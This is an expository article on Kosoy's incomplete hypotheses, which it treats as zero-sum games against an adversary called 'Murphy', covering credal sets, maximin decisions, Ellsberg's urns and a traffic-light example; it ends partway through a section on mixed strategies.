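# Incomplete hypotheses as zero-sum games against "Murphy", and the maximin decisions they lead to

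## Why a learner would use hypotheses that leave things open

An incomplete hypothesis describes some regularities of an environment and leaves the rest open. For example, "It never rains here in July" rules out rain in July but gives no probability of rain for any other day. Most of learning theory works with complete hypotheses, which assign a probability to every possible observation at every moment. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in the mathematical theory of AI alignment, proposed reading an incomplete hypothesis as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The learner plays against an imagined opponent named Murphy, who settles everything the hypothesis leaves open in the way that is worst for the learner. The learner looks for the course of action with the best guaranteed result, which is called the maximin value. The subject belongs partly to decision theory and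 partly to reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn to act well from the rewards that follow its actions.

### Agents, environments and priors

In reinforcement learning, an agent and an environment interact in rounds. In each round the agent performs an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number that measures how good the result is. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this loop for AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal learning agent. The history is the record of actions and observations so far. A policy maps each history to an action or a distribution over actions. An environment maps a history and the agent's latest action to a probability distribution over the next observation.

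*An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* illustrates these terms with a bird in front of three levers, each of which may release seeds. The probabilities can depend on the history. For example, one lever might release seeds for certain if the bird used a different lever last time, and with probability 0.5 otherwise. A hypothesis is complete if it specifies these probabilities for every history and action.

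A Bayesian learner starts with a list of complete hypotheses and a prior that gives each one a weight. After every observation, it multiplies each weight by the probability of that observation under the hypothesis, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. Its forecast is the weighted average of the hypotheses' forecasts. In Hutter's HeavenHell environment, going left on the first action leads to heaven forever, and going right leads to hell forever. A second environment reverses the two directions. Suppose the prior gives 0.4 to HeavenHell and 0.6 to the reversed version, and the reward per round is 1 in heaven and 0 in hell. The expected reward per round is then 0.4 for going left and 0.6 for going right, so the Bayes-optimal policy goes right. If the agent then finds itself in heaven, the weight of the reversed version rises to 1, because that observation had probability zero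 under HeavenHell.

Learners of this kind have strong guarantees if the true environment is among their hypotheses, an assumption called realizability. If the learner's prior gives the true environment positive probability, a theorem on the merging of opinions shows that its forecasts converge to the true probabilities. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy pointed out that a Bayesian whose prior omits the truth has no comparable guarantee. Some results cover ergodic environments, roughly those that settle into stable long-run statistics, but she considers that condition too strong for realistic cases.

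### When the truth is missing from the prior

Realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the learner's hypotheses, is stronger than it looks. A learner has to compute with every one of its hypotheses, so it needs more computation than any single one of them. Kosoy (2017) concluded in *Forecasting using incomplete models* that the realizable setting requires an environment simpler than the observer. An environment that includes the learner's own hardware, or a few thousand people, is not simpler than the learner.

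For any Bayesian learner, we can construct an environment that cannot be on its list of hypotheses. The learner forecasts each bit of a sequence, and the environment then outputs 1 if the learner gave 1 a probability below one half, and 0 otherwise. The learner never gives the bit that appears a probability above one half, so it never predicts better than a coin toss, even though the sequence is deterministic and anyone able to run the learner can compute it. If the sequence had been among the hypotheses with positive weight, the forecasts would have converged on it, by the merging theorem.

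A second learner can act as this contrary sequence, for instance in a game where one player wins by matching the other's choice and the other wins by avoiding a match. For Bayesian players to learn each other's behaviour, each prior must give some weight to what the other player actually does. Meeting this requirement is known as the grain of truth problem. AIXI's hypotheses are the computable environments, but AIXI itself is uncomputable, so when two AIXI agents meet, neither one's prior includes the other. Kosoy observed in an early post on the problem that limits on computing power do not help, because an agent that works with a prior over environments of capped complexity will itself exceed the cap.

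One known solution uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about the output of randomised programs which may themselves consult the device. It answers at random in borderline cases where any fixed answer would produce a contradiction. Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein proved that certain learners with access to such an oracle converge to an equilibrium when they play one another. Kosoy granted that this shows the problem can be solved in principle, but objected that there are many reflective oracles and the result needs all players to share one, which comes close to picking the equilibrium for every game in advance.

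When the truth is missing from a learner's hypotheses, this does harm mainly because the learner often cannot tell that something is wrong. For example, suppose a learner gives equal weight to two complete hypotheses about a sequence of bits. Under High, each bit is independently 1 with probability 0.8. Under Low, that probability is 0.4. The sequence is actually 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. High gives each pair of one 1 and one 0 probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and Low gives it 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so every pair multiplies the odds in favour of Low by 1.5. After 20 pairs the odds are about 3,325 to 1, and the learner is 99.97% sure of Low.

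Suppose that in each round the learner may stake 1 at even odds on either value of the next bit, or pass. Under Low, the best choice in every round is to bet on 0, with an expected gain of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Betting this way, the learner wins 1 in every even-numbered round and loses 1 in every odd-numbered round. Its average gain is zero, yet its confidence in Low keeps rising.

This particular learner would soon predict well if we added the complete hypothesis "odd bits are 1, even bits are 0" to its list. But suppose the odd bits come from a process that the learner cannot compute, such as a rival who sees the learner's forecast for each odd bit before choosing it. Then no complete hypothesis on the list is true, even though the even bits, half of the sequence, are still as predictable as before.

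### The even bits

The hypothesis "every even-numbered bit is 0" fits that situation because it does not constrain the odd bits. An agent that relies on it bets on 0 in the even rounds and passes in the odd ones. This earns 1 in each even round, an average of 0.5 per round, however the odd bits are generated. Kosoy used a similar example on AXRP and noted that the unconstrained bits could even be uncomputable.

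A Bayesian cannot get the same effect by spreading the prior over all the ways the odd bits might go, because any such prior averages out to a single distribution, which gives a definite probability for each odd bit. If that probability is one half, a bet that pays 1.1 when an odd bit is 0 and loses 1 when it is 1 looks favourable, with an expected gain of 0.05. But a rival who controls the odd bits can make the Bayesian lose it every time. On AXRP, Kosoy explained the underlying problem in terms of complexity: a Bayesian whose hypotheses all have low complexity gives probability 1 to the false claim that the world has low complexity.

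Bayesian mixtures can still learn partial regularities. The hardest test is Solomonoff induction, an idealised mixture over an enormous class of programs that gives shorter programs more weight. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane studied a close relative of the even-bits example, in which every even bit repeats the bit before it. They used the predictor's own forecasts to choose the odd bits, and built a sequence on which the probability it gives the correct even bit does not converge to 1. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) recounts that this failure concerns the ordinary version of Solomonoff induction, whose probabilities may add up to less than 1. The normalised version learns every computable pattern of this kind.

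Kusum then proves a broader result for a mixture built with a reflective oracle. Let a hypothesis give, for each history, a computable lower bound l and upper bound u on the probability that the next bit is 1. Write d_t for the distance between the mixture's forecast in round t and the permitted interval. If the true distribution respects the bounds, then

2 · E[d_1² + d_2² + d_3² + …] ≤ (K(l,u) + C) · ln 2,

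where K(l,u) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the bounds and C is a constant. The forecasts therefore approach the permitted intervals with probability 1. For the even-bits hypothesis the interval is the single point 0 at even positions and the whole range from 0 to 1 at odd ones. If K(l,u) + C came to 100 bits, the expected number of rounds with a forecast more than 0.1 outside its interval would be at most 100 × 0.693 / (2 × 0.01), or about 3,466.

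The proof compares the mixture with a second predictor, which takes each of the mixture's forecasts and moves it to the nearest value in the permitted interval. Whenever the mixture's forecast is outside the interval, the second predictor has a better expected score. But the oracle puts the second predictor in the class that the mixture averages over, and no predictor in that class can beat the mixture's total score by more than a fixed amount. The mixture's forecasts must therefore converge to the interval.

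So we shouldn't motivate incomplete hypotheses by claiming that no Bayesian mixture can find them. But Kusum's predictor needs an oracle that no computer can implement exactly, and the theorem is about forecasts. At the odd positions, the predictor still outputs a number between 0 and 1, and an agent that treats this number as a probability will still take the rival's bets.

### Credal sets and Ellsberg's urns

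Kosoy represents an incomplete hypothesis as a convex set of probability distributions over sequences of observations, meaning that the set contains every mixture of its members. A credal set is a convex set of distributions that is also closed, meaning that it includes its boundary. In the even-bits example, the hypothesis allows the first two bits to be either 00 or 10. The credal set for those two bits consists of all distributions that give 10 probability q and 00 probability 1 − q, where q can be anything from 0 to 1.

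Credal sets can also exclude some probability distributions. For a single yes-or-no event, the set is an interval of probabilities, such as 0.3 to 0.45. Kosoy gives the example of a sensor with three possible readings, each with a probability of at least 0.1. This covers any process seen through a sensor that outputs a uniformly random reading 30% of the time. The noise has known probabilities, but the uncertainty about the underlying process is Knightian, meaning that no probabilities are attached to it. The term comes from the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished such uncertainty from measurable risk in 1921.

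An agent that holds a credal set needs a rule for choosing. The one that Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, adopts works as follows. For each action a, compute the expected reward under every distribution ν in the credal set κ and keep the lowest figure, the worst-case expectation of that action. Then choose the action for which this figure is highest:

a* = argmax_a min_{ν ∈ κ} E_{b∼ν}[r(a, b)],

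where b is the unknown state of the world and r(a, b) the reward. The demand that κ be closed and convex costs nothing here. The expected reward under a mixture of two distributions lies between the expected rewards under each, so adding the mixtures never lowers the minimum.

Daniel Ellsberg's urns, from 1961, are the standard illustration. Urn I holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Urn II holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. Bet A pays $100 if a ball from urn I is red, and bet B pays $100 if it is black. Bets C and D are the same bets on urn II. Subjects usually value A and B equally and C and D equally, but value C less than A. Kosoy shows that no prior reproduces these preferences. If a Bayesian gives red in urn II the probability q, then C is worth 100q and D is worth 100(1 − q). These add up to 100 for every q, as do the values of A and B, so C and D cannot both be worth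 less than A and B.

A credal set produces this pattern directly. Suppose the share of red balls in urn II lies between 0.5 − t and 0.5 + t. Buying bet C at price p has a worst-case expectation of 100(0.5 − t) − p, which is at least zero exactly when p is at most 100(0.5 − t). The bet is therefore worth $100(0.5 − t), and by symmetry so is D. Urn I corresponds to t = 0, so its bets are worth $50. For urn II, each bet is worth $40 if t = 0.1 and nothing if t = 0.5, which represents complete ignorance of the urn.

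A Bayesian with a single pessimistic prior could not value bets this way. Suppose someone owns both C and D when t = 0.1. One of the two bets must pay, so the pair is worth $100 for certain, although each bet alone is worth $40. The worst red share is 0.4 for C and 0.6 for D, so no single prior can be the worst for both.

Ellsberg's subjects show only how people choose, so a committed Bayesian can answer that they choose badly. Kosoy instead argues for the rule based on what it lets a learner guarantee when the environment is too complex to model.

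### Murphy

In a short note on incomplete models, Kosoy called the minimum in this rule Murphy, as in Murphy's law. The agent commits to a policy, and Murphy, who knows the policy, picks the distribution in the credal set that gives it the lowest expected reward. The maximin value is the highest expected reward the agent can guarantee whatever Murphy picks. In the betting game above, this value is 0.5 per round, because Murphy controls the odd bits but can't use them against an agent that passes. With bet C, Murphy sets the red share to 0.4. In some games, the value also depends on whether the agent may toss a coin that Murphy cannot see.

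Murphy cannot change the odds that a hypothesis specifies. Urn I holds 50 balls of each colour, so Murphy cannot make the drawn ball black. Bet A's worst outcome is a payoff of zero, but its worst-case expectation is $50. An agent that maximised its worst outcome instead of its worst-case expectation would value the bets on both urns at zero and have no reason to prefer one to the other.

A hypothesis can also constrain Murphy too little to be useful. Suppose a chess player's only hypothesis is that the board will always show a legal position. Whatever move the player makes, Murphy can respond with a position in which the player is checkmated, so all moves have the same maximin value and the hypothesis gives the player no reason to prefer one over another.

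Murphy is "just a mathematical representation of risk-aversion" towards the part of the uncertainty that has no odds, Kosoy writes, whereas the opponent in a game is a real agent or algorithm. An enemy, a friend or a careless assistant may have filled urn II. If it holds 55 red balls, a person who bought bet C for $40 gains $15 on average. The buyer does depend on the hypothesis being true. If the urn holds 30 red balls, a share outside the hypothesis's range of 0.4 to 0.6, the same purchase loses $10 on average.

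### Where the idea came from

Worst-case choice is much older than its use in reinforcement learning. Abraham Wald built a theory of statistical decisions around it in the 1940s. His rule is called minimax because it minimises the maximum loss; the same rule applied to rewards is called maximin. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for preferences under which a person chooses as if maximising the lowest expected utility over a set of priors. Kosoy told AXRP that she had heard only vaguely of this literature, known as imprecise probability, when she had her own idea. She described the link to reinforcement learning as the main novelty.

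Kosoy came to incomplete hypotheses through the grain of truth problem. Her early post on that problem already used convex sets of environments, but paired them with Leonard Savage's minimax regret rule, which picks the policy whose largest shortfall against the best alternative is smallest. She avoided plain maximin because it can fail to give any guidance. If one credal set contains every possible setting of a row of levers, no policy can guarantee more than the minimum reward, even after a lever has given high rewards for a hundred rounds. A follow-up post on minimax forecasting returned to worst-case expected reward because the mathematics was simpler. It dealt with environments that the agent's actions do not influence, and kept separate incomplete models in a prior instead of merging everything into one set. Kosoy proved there that an agent eventually gets at least the reward that any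 true model in its prior guarantees.

The 2017 paper left out actions and proved a convergence theorem for forecasts, using a countable list of incomplete models. Its environments are "partially realizable", meaning that they must satisfy a model on the list. Within that model, an adversary may choose the distribution and may even react to the forecasts. Kosoy was then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2018) presented the result as a way to make predictions about environments at least as complex as the agent itself. The later note that introduced Murphy brought actions back and applied the game to problems in which something in the environment predicts the agent's choices.

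From 2020 Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed the approach into infra-Bayesianism, a theory of belief, updating and learning with incomplete hypotheses. They did so partly because an agent that updates each distribution in a plain credal set separately by Bayes' rule can end up preferring actions that contradict the plan it first rated best. Infra-Bayesianism fixes this by using richer objects than credal sets. In a 2024 thesis, Kosoy returned to ordinary credal sets for the simpler setting of repeated choices among options with no lasting state, and proved bounds on how much reward a learner gives up while it finds out which hypothesis is true.

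## Writing a hypothesis as a game against Murphy

An agent can't apply the maximin rule to a sentence such as "it never rains here in July". A designer first has to turn the sentence into the rules of a game, which takes four steps:

1. List the agent's actions, the observations that can follow, and the reward for each pair of action and observation.
2. State the regularities that hold in every round.
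3. Leave every remaining choice to Murphy.
4. Decide what Murphy knows when he chooses.

The observation usually has to include more than the reward. For instance, a city that controls its traffic lights cares about waiting times, but the regularities it knows of may concern the number of cars on each road. An agent that saw only the waiting times would find those regularities much harder to learn.

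The designer also chooses the length of a round. With one bit per round, the hypothesis "every even-numbered bit is 0" gives different rules for odd and even rounds. With two bits per round, the rule in every round is that the second bit is 0. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) lets a whole episode of many steps count as one round. The action is then the agent's policy for the episode, and the observation is the record of everything that happened in it.

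The line between regularities and Murphy's choices depends on the application. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe the robot's movements and the objects it handles fairly well, but not the people around it, who may also react to how it treated them earlier. For a self-driving car, physics and common driving habits predict part of the traffic, while Murphy chooses the quirks of individual drivers and the unknown objects that come within range of the car's sensors. In their last example, a system that manages a portfolio of shares, some of Murphy's moves come from real opponents, traders who study the system's past behaviour to profit from it.

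In the games that Kosoy studies, the agent picks an action first, and Murphy then picks a distribution from the set that belongs to that action. This is the cautious assumption, and it can greatly reduce the reward the agent can guarantee. Suppose a bird may pull one of two levers, and exactly one has seeds behind it. If Murphy places the seeds after seeing the bird's choice, the bird gets nothing. If he must place them the night before, a bird that tosses a fair coin finds them with probability 0.5. A designer who knows the seeds are placed the night before can add "toss a coin and pull that lever" to the list of actions, and state as a regularity that this action yields seeds with probability 0.5.

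### The map from actions to credal sets

Formally, an incomplete hypothesis M maps each action a to a credal set M(a) of distributions over observations. Appel and Kosoy call M(a) a menu of choices for the environment. If every menu contains one distribution, Murphy has nothing to choose, and the agent faces an ordinary decision with known odds.

An environment θ gives a distribution θ(h)(a) over the next observation for each history h and action a. It is consistent with M if

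θ(h)(a) ∈ M(a) for every history h and every action a.

M is a true hypothesis if the real environment is consistent with it, however little it specifies. The worst-case expected reward of an action and the maximin value of the hypothesis are

f_M(a) = min_{μ ∈ M(a)} E_{o∼μ}[r(a, o)] and V(M) = max_a f_M(a).

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) uses an example with two levers, each of which gives a reward of either 1 or 0. Lever 1 gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and lever 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The worst-case expected rewards are therefore 0.3 and 0.4. The maximin value is 0.4, which the agent guarantees by always pulling lever 2.

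Many environments are consistent with this hypothesis. Lever 2 might pay with probability 0.8 in odd rounds and 0.4 in even ones, or its probability might drop from 0.8 to 0.4 once the agent has pulled it three times in a row. Murphy may change his choice every round and base it on anything that has happened so far. But an environment in which lever 2's probability alternates between 0.2 and 1 is inconsistent with the hypothesis, even though the average of 0.6 lies inside the interval, because the probability has to lie inside the interval after every history.

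A designer's knowledge doesn't always come as a closed convex set. Suppose an urn of 100 balls holds either 25 or 75 red ones, and a bet pays $100 if the drawn ball is red. The bet's worst-case expected payoff is $25. Adding mixtures of the two distributions doesn't change this, because a mixture's expected payoff is never below the lower of the two. Mixtures also give Murphy no new options in repeated play, because he can already toss his own coin each round to choose between the two distributions.

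Adding the boundary doesn't change the worst-case value either. If we know only that the share of red balls is above 0.25, no permitted distribution makes the bet worth exactly $25, but some come as close as we like. Including 0.25 lets Murphy reach that limit. The designer can therefore replace any set of distributions with its closed convex hull, the smallest closed convex set that contains it.

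### Traffic lights

Kosoy illustrates the whole procedure with a city that has three roads. One runs from a residential neighbourhood A to the beach B, one from A to the cinema C, and one from D to E. The DE road crosses each of the other two once, and both intersections have traffic lights.

Each day the agent sets four durations. At the beach intersection, drivers from A get x_Bg seconds of green and x_Br seconds of red, and at the cinema intersection they get x_Cg and x_Cr. The DE drivers have red whenever the drivers from A have green. The observation y consists of the day's traffic on the three roads, y_AB, y_AC and y_DE, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward is minus the total time that drivers spend at red lights:

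r(x, y) = −½ · [(x_Br²·y_AB + x_Bg²·y_DE)/(x_Bg + x_Br) + (x_Cr²·y_AC + x_Cg²·y_DE)/(x_Cg + x_Cr)].

The squares arise because a longer red light is more likely to stop a driver and also makes the driver wait longer. A driver on the way to the beach meets a red light with probability x_Br/(x_Bg + x_Br) and then waits x_Br/2 seconds on average. The formula ignores queues.

Kosoy assumes two regularities. The expected traffic from D to E is a constant, θ_DE. The residents of A want a constant amount of leisure, so their trips to the beach and the cinema together have a constant expectation, θ_A. How these trips divide between beach and cinema depends on the weather, the films on show and even the light settings, which the residents know before they set out. This division is Murphy's choice. The credal set is

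κ_θ = {ζ : E_ζ[y_DE] = θ_DE and E_ζ[y_AB + y_AC] = θ_A},

where ζ is a distribution over the day's traffic. The set is the same for all light settings, and it fixes only expectations, so the actual number of trips can still vary at random from day to day.

The agent doesn't know the two constants, but Murphy doesn't choose them. Each pair of values gives a separate hypothesis, and the agent has to learn which one is true.

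Suppose a full cycle of green and red always lasts 60 seconds, each duration lies between 10 and 50 seconds, θ_A = 0.8, and θ_DE = 0.5. If the agent gives beach drivers 20 seconds of red and cinema drivers 40, the expected wait is 20²/120 = 3.3 seconds for a trip to the beach and 40²/120 = 13.3 seconds for a trip to the cinema, so Murphy sends everyone to the cinema. The DE traffic adds 8.3, so the expected total is 0.8 × 13.3 + 8.3 = 19.0.

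The agent does better with equal settings at both intersections, because Murphy's choice then makes no difference. Making one red light shorter than the other gains nothing in the worst case and costs the DE drivers time. With r seconds of red for the drivers from A at both intersections, the expected total is

(0.8·r² + (60 − r)²)/120,

which is lowest at r = 33.3, where it equals 13.3. The maximin value is therefore −13.3.

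The best setting depends on the constants, so an agent benefits from learning them. If θ_DE were 0.2 instead of 0.5, the best red time would be 20 seconds, for a total of 8.0, while staying at 33.3 seconds would give 9.8. Data on how past trips were split between the beach and the cinema doesn't improve the guarantee under this hypothesis, because Murphy can choose a new split every day.

Murphy's choices can also affect the outcome through odds that he doesn't control. In another of Kosoy's examples, a doctor prescribes doses of several drugs to a patient who may have symptoms A, B and C each month. Earlier studies give the probability of A, and the probability of C for each combination of A and B, up to some constants that differ between patients. Symptom B is poorly understood, so Murphy chooses its probability. In a simplified version without A, C might have probability 0.6 at a certain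 dose if B occurs and 0.2 if it does not. If Murphy gives B probability q, then C has probability 0.2 + 0.4q, so he can set the probability of C anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6.

### One choice by Murphy or many

Treating something as an unknown constant instead of a choice Murphy makes repeatedly can change the game completely. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.2 or 0.8. Before each of 100 tosses, the agent may stake 1 at even odds on heads or tails, or pass.

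Suppose first that Murphy picks the bias separately for each toss. If the agent bets on heads, he picks 0.2, and the expected result is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. If it bets on tails, he picks 0.8, and the expected result is again −0.6. Passing yields 0, so the maximin value is 0. Earlier tosses don't help the agent predict the next one, because Murphy can still pick 0.2 after ninety heads in a row.

Now suppose that Murphy fixes the bias once, before the first toss. The agent can pass five times and then bet on whichever side came up more often in those five tosses, for the remaining 95. The majority is on the favoured side with probability 0.942, whichever bias Murphy picked. The agent's expected gain is then at least

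95 × 0.6 × (0.942 − 0.058) = 50.4,

compared with 60 for an agent that knew the bias from the start. But if an agent followed this policy while Murphy could pick the bias anew, he would set it against every one of the 95 bets, and the expected result would be −57.

A map M on single tosses always describes the game in which Murphy chooses again at each toss, because consistency is defined separately for each round. The designer can express a one-off choice in two ways. One is to list two hypotheses, one with a bias of 0.2 throughout and one with a bias of 0.8 throughout, and let the agent learn which is true. The traffic example treats θ_A and θ_DE in this way. The other is to count the whole series of 100 tosses as one round, with the agent's betting policy as its action. The credal set then contains two distributions over series, one for each bias, and their mixtures. In a mixture, the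 coin's bias is uncertain but stays the same throughout the series. Taking the convex hull toss by toss would be a mistake, because it would allow any bias from 0.2 to 0.8 at each toss.

In the two-lever example of Aryal and colleagues, the probabilities are set anew each round, so their agent keeps pulling lever 2 even if lever 1 repeatedly pays more. They defend this because a hostile mechanism could make lever 1 look attractive and then lower its odds whenever the agent pulled it. This is right for their hypothesis, but that hypothesis would be the wrong one to use if a designer had good reason to think the odds were stable. With fixed probabilities of 0.7 for lever 1 and 0.4 for lever 2, an agent that could learn them would approach an average of 0.7 per round, while an agent that always pulled lever 2 would average 0.4.

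### How specific to make a hypothesis

A hypothesis M is more specific than another hypothesis M′ if M(a) is a subset of M′(a) for every action a. Its maximin value is then at least as high. To prove this, let a′ be the best action under M′. Murphy has no options under M that he lacks under M′, so

V(M) ≥ f_M(a′) ≥ f_M′(a′) = V(M′).

In the traffic example, suppose we add the regularity that trips to the beach have an expectation of 0.7 and trips to the cinema 0.1. The agent can now fit each intersection to its own traffic, with 25 seconds of red for beach drivers and 50 for cinema drivers. The expected waiting time falls from 13.3 to 11.25.

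Some added regularities don't change the value. If we learn that lever 2 pays with probability at most 0.6, rather than at most 0.8, its worst case is still 0.4. A regularity raises the value only if it rules out the choices that Murphy would have made.

Kosoy told Filan (2021), the host of AXRP, that credal sets have their own logic. The intersection of two sets corresponds to "and", since its members satisfy both regularities, and the convex hull of their union corresponds to "or". Therefore, "and" never gives a lower value than either hypothesis alone, and "or" never gives a higher one.

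The other extreme is a hypothesis that permits everything, so M(a) contains all distributions for every action. Murphy picks the worst observation for whatever the agent does. If every action can lead to the lowest possible reward, that reward is the maximin value and all actions tie, as for the chess player who knows only that the board will show a legal position. An action with a safe reward above that minimum does better. In the coin game, an agent that knows nothing about the coin can still guarantee 0 by passing.

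The most specific hypothesis available isn't always the best choice, because its higher value is guaranteed only if it is true. But a designer can use several hypotheses, and more than one can be true, since any environment consistent with M is also consistent with every less specific hypothesis. Appel and Kosoy point out that if an algorithm has low regret against every hypothesis on its list, its average reward will be close to, or above, the highest maximin value among the true ones. A city could therefore list both traffic hypotheses, the one with a fixed division of trips and the one in which Murphy chooses the division. An algorithm with low regret against both would approach a waiting time of 11.25 or less if the division really is constant, and 13.3 or less if it isn't.

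### Common mistakes

If a designer leaves too much to Murphy, the guaranteed value is low and the agent may stop learning from experience. For example, if the city let Murphy choose the total number of trips as well as their division, he would fill all three roads every day. The agent's best response would be 30 seconds of red and green everywhere, with a total waiting time of 30 instead of 13.3. It would keep these settings no matter how many quiet days it observed.

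Aryal and colleagues measured a loss of this kind in a second experiment with two levers. One lever gives a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know at first which is which. In "risky" worlds, the better lever also has some chance of giving a reward of −1,000. The type of world stays the same for the whole run, and the agent treats it as Murphy's choice. The agent avoided the better lever because it might give the −1,000 reward. When only 1% of worlds were risky, its median loss compared with the best policy was 39.6, against 0.4 for a Bayesian agent that knew the true proportion. The levers differ by 0.4 per pull in safe worlds, so a loss of 39.6 is equivalent to pulling the worse lever 99 times.

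The opposite mistake is to deny Murphy something that the world can do. The agent then relies on a guarantee that doesn't hold. If the city trusts the fixed division of trips and the residents switch, so that 0.7 go to the cinema and 0.1 to the beach, the expected waiting time is 20.6 instead of the 11.25 guaranteed under the hypothesis. With the less specific hypothesis, it would have stayed at 13.3. A Bayesian prior can go wrong in much the same way. In the experiment with the trap, when 99% of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that gave risky worlds a probability of 1% had a median loss of about 610, while the agent that left the type of world to Murphy lost 9.6.

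When a hypothesis gives Murphy too little freedom, the usual sign is that the agent's average reward stays well below the maximin value after the agent has had time to learn the constants. One bad day is weak evidence of this, because the guarantee is about expected reward. A good average doesn't confirm the hypothesis, since one of its rules may be violated for a long time without harming the agent.

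Regularities can also contradict each other. If a designer states that at least 60% of the balls in an urn are red and at least 50% are black, no distribution satisfies both, so the credal set is empty. By convention the minimum over an empty set is infinite, so a bet on this urn looks better than any other action. Kosoy deliberately uses empty sets to represent events that cannot happen, which helps with problems involving predictors, but an accidental empty set makes the agent's choice meaningless. An infinite value in the results is therefore a reason to check whether the stated regularities contradict each other.

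Murphy is only the minimum in the formula for f_M(a), so a subtler error is to treat him as a character who lives in the environment. This error could lead someone to conclude, for example, that an agent should burn its fuel to stop Murphy from using it to do harm. Burning fuel helps only if the credal sets contain worse outcomes when more fuel is left, and the designer should then have a reason to believe the world works that way.

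## Computing the maximin value, with and without randomisation

In the traffic example, the agent committed to one setting of the lights, and Murphy then chose the worst traffic for that setting. In some games, an agent can guarantee a higher expected payoff by tossing a coin that Murphy can't see. The same game can therefore have two maximin values, one in pure strategies and one in mixed strategies, and a designer has to know which one the agent can guarantee.

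A pure strategy uses no randomness hidden from Murphy. With a mixed strategy, the agent draws its action at random, and Murphy knows the odds but not the draw. Suppose Murphy picks from the same credal set K whatever the agent does, and let r(a, b) be the reward when the agent plays a and Murphy's side of the game comes out as b. The two values are

V_pure = max_a min_{μ ∈ K} E_{b∼μ}[r(a, b)] and V_mixed = max_σ min_{μ ∈ K} E_{a∼σ, b∼μ}[r(a, b)],

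where σ is a distribution over actions, and a and b are independent. V_mixed is never below V_pure, because σ can put all its weight on one action.

### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, the agent and Murphy each show one side of a penny. The agent gets a reward of 1 if the sides match and 0 if they differ. If the agent always shows heads, Murphy shows tails, and if it always shows tails, he shows heads, so V_pure = 0. If the agent shows heads with probability p, its expected reward is p when Murphy shows heads and 1 − p when he shows tails. The agent can guarantee the smaller of these in expectation, which is highest at p = 1/2, so V_mixed = 1/2.

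Now reverse the order, so that Murphy commits first and the agent replies. In pure strategies the agent then always matches and earns 1, compared with 0 when it had to commit first. In mixed strategies the order makes no difference. If Murphy shows heads with probability q, the agent's best reply earns the larger of q and 1 − q, and Murphy keeps this down to 1/2 by choosing q = 1/2. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two orders agree in every finite zero-sum game with mixed strategies:

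max_σ min_μ E[r(a, b)] = min_μ max_σ E[r(a, b)].

This is the minimax theorem. It also holds when Murphy has to pick μ from a credal set K instead of from all distributions.

Randomising doesn't always raise the guarantee. Suppose the hypothesis says that Murphy's penny shows heads with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8. Showing heads guarantees 0.6, and no mixture can beat this, because Murphy can choose 0.6 and heads is then the best reply. If the range is 0.3 to 0.6 instead, randomising helps, because showing tails guarantees only 0.4 and a fair toss guarantees 0.5.

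In the traffic example, randomising would only lengthen the expected wait, even if drivers didn't know the settings. Suppose the city gives beach drivers 20 seconds of red on half the days and 40 on the other half, in a 60-second cycle. Their expected wait per trip is (20² + 40²)/240 = 8.3 seconds, compared with 30²/120 = 7.5 seconds under a constant 30 seconds of red. The expected wait on the DE road rises by the same amount. For a fixed cycle, the expected wait grows with the square of the red time, so a constant red time always gives a shorter expected wait than a random mixture with the same average.

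### Before or after the draw

A coin toss helps the agent in matching pennies only if Murphy chooses without knowing how it landed. If he can look at the agent's penny before he shows his own, he mismatches every time, and the agent earns 0 whatever odds it used. Li, Zanuttini and Ventos (2025) use this example in *The Complexity of Pure Maxmin Strategies in Two-Player Extensive-Form Games* to show that a random strategy can lose value when the opponent has more information.

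The hypotheses in the previous section always give Murphy this advantage, because he picks a distribution from M(a) after the agent has settled on a. If the agent draws a from a distribution σ, its guarantee is

Σ_a σ(a) · f_M(a) ≤ max_a f_M(a) = V(M),

since an average over actions never exceeds the value of the best action. Randomising therefore can't help when Murphy sees the action first.

The order of events is only a rough guide to what Murphy knows about the toss. He may move after it without knowing the result, if the agent keeps its penny covered, or move before it and still anticipate the result, if part of the environment can predict the agent's coin, as Omega might.

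In matching pennies, an agent with a pure strategy gains nothing by hiding its action, because Murphy knows the strategy and can work out the action. Li and colleagues apply the same reasoning to games with many moves. If the game has no chance events, letting the opponent see every move doesn't change the pure maximin value, provided he never loses track of whether he has already made a given choice.

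### Hiding a coin inside the hypothesis

We don't need a separate theory for mixed strategies. Kosoy treats them as a special case of pure ones, in which the agent's actions are the distributions σ. She has also described the same reduction as giving the agent an external random number generator, where the hypothesis includes the assumption that the generator is hidden from the rest of the environment. The bird that could toss a coin to choose its lever was an example.

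To write this down, let the observation record both Murphy's choice b and the agent's draw a. The hypothesis leaves b to Murphy but states that a follows the odds σ whatever b is:

M(σ) = {μ : μ(a | b) = σ(a) for every a and every b that has positive probability}.

If the hypothesis also restricts Murphy's choice, we require the distribution of b to lie in K. Murphy now sees the agent's whole action, σ, and the pure maximin value of this new game equals the mixed maximin value of the old one.

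In matching pennies, the new action is a number p, the probability that the agent's coin lands heads. Murphy sees p and then picks q, the probability that his penny shows heads. The four outcomes have the following probabilities.

| | Murphy shows heads | Murphy shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's coin lands heads | pq | p(1 − q) |
| Agent's coin lands tails | (1 − p)q | (1 − p)(1 − q) |

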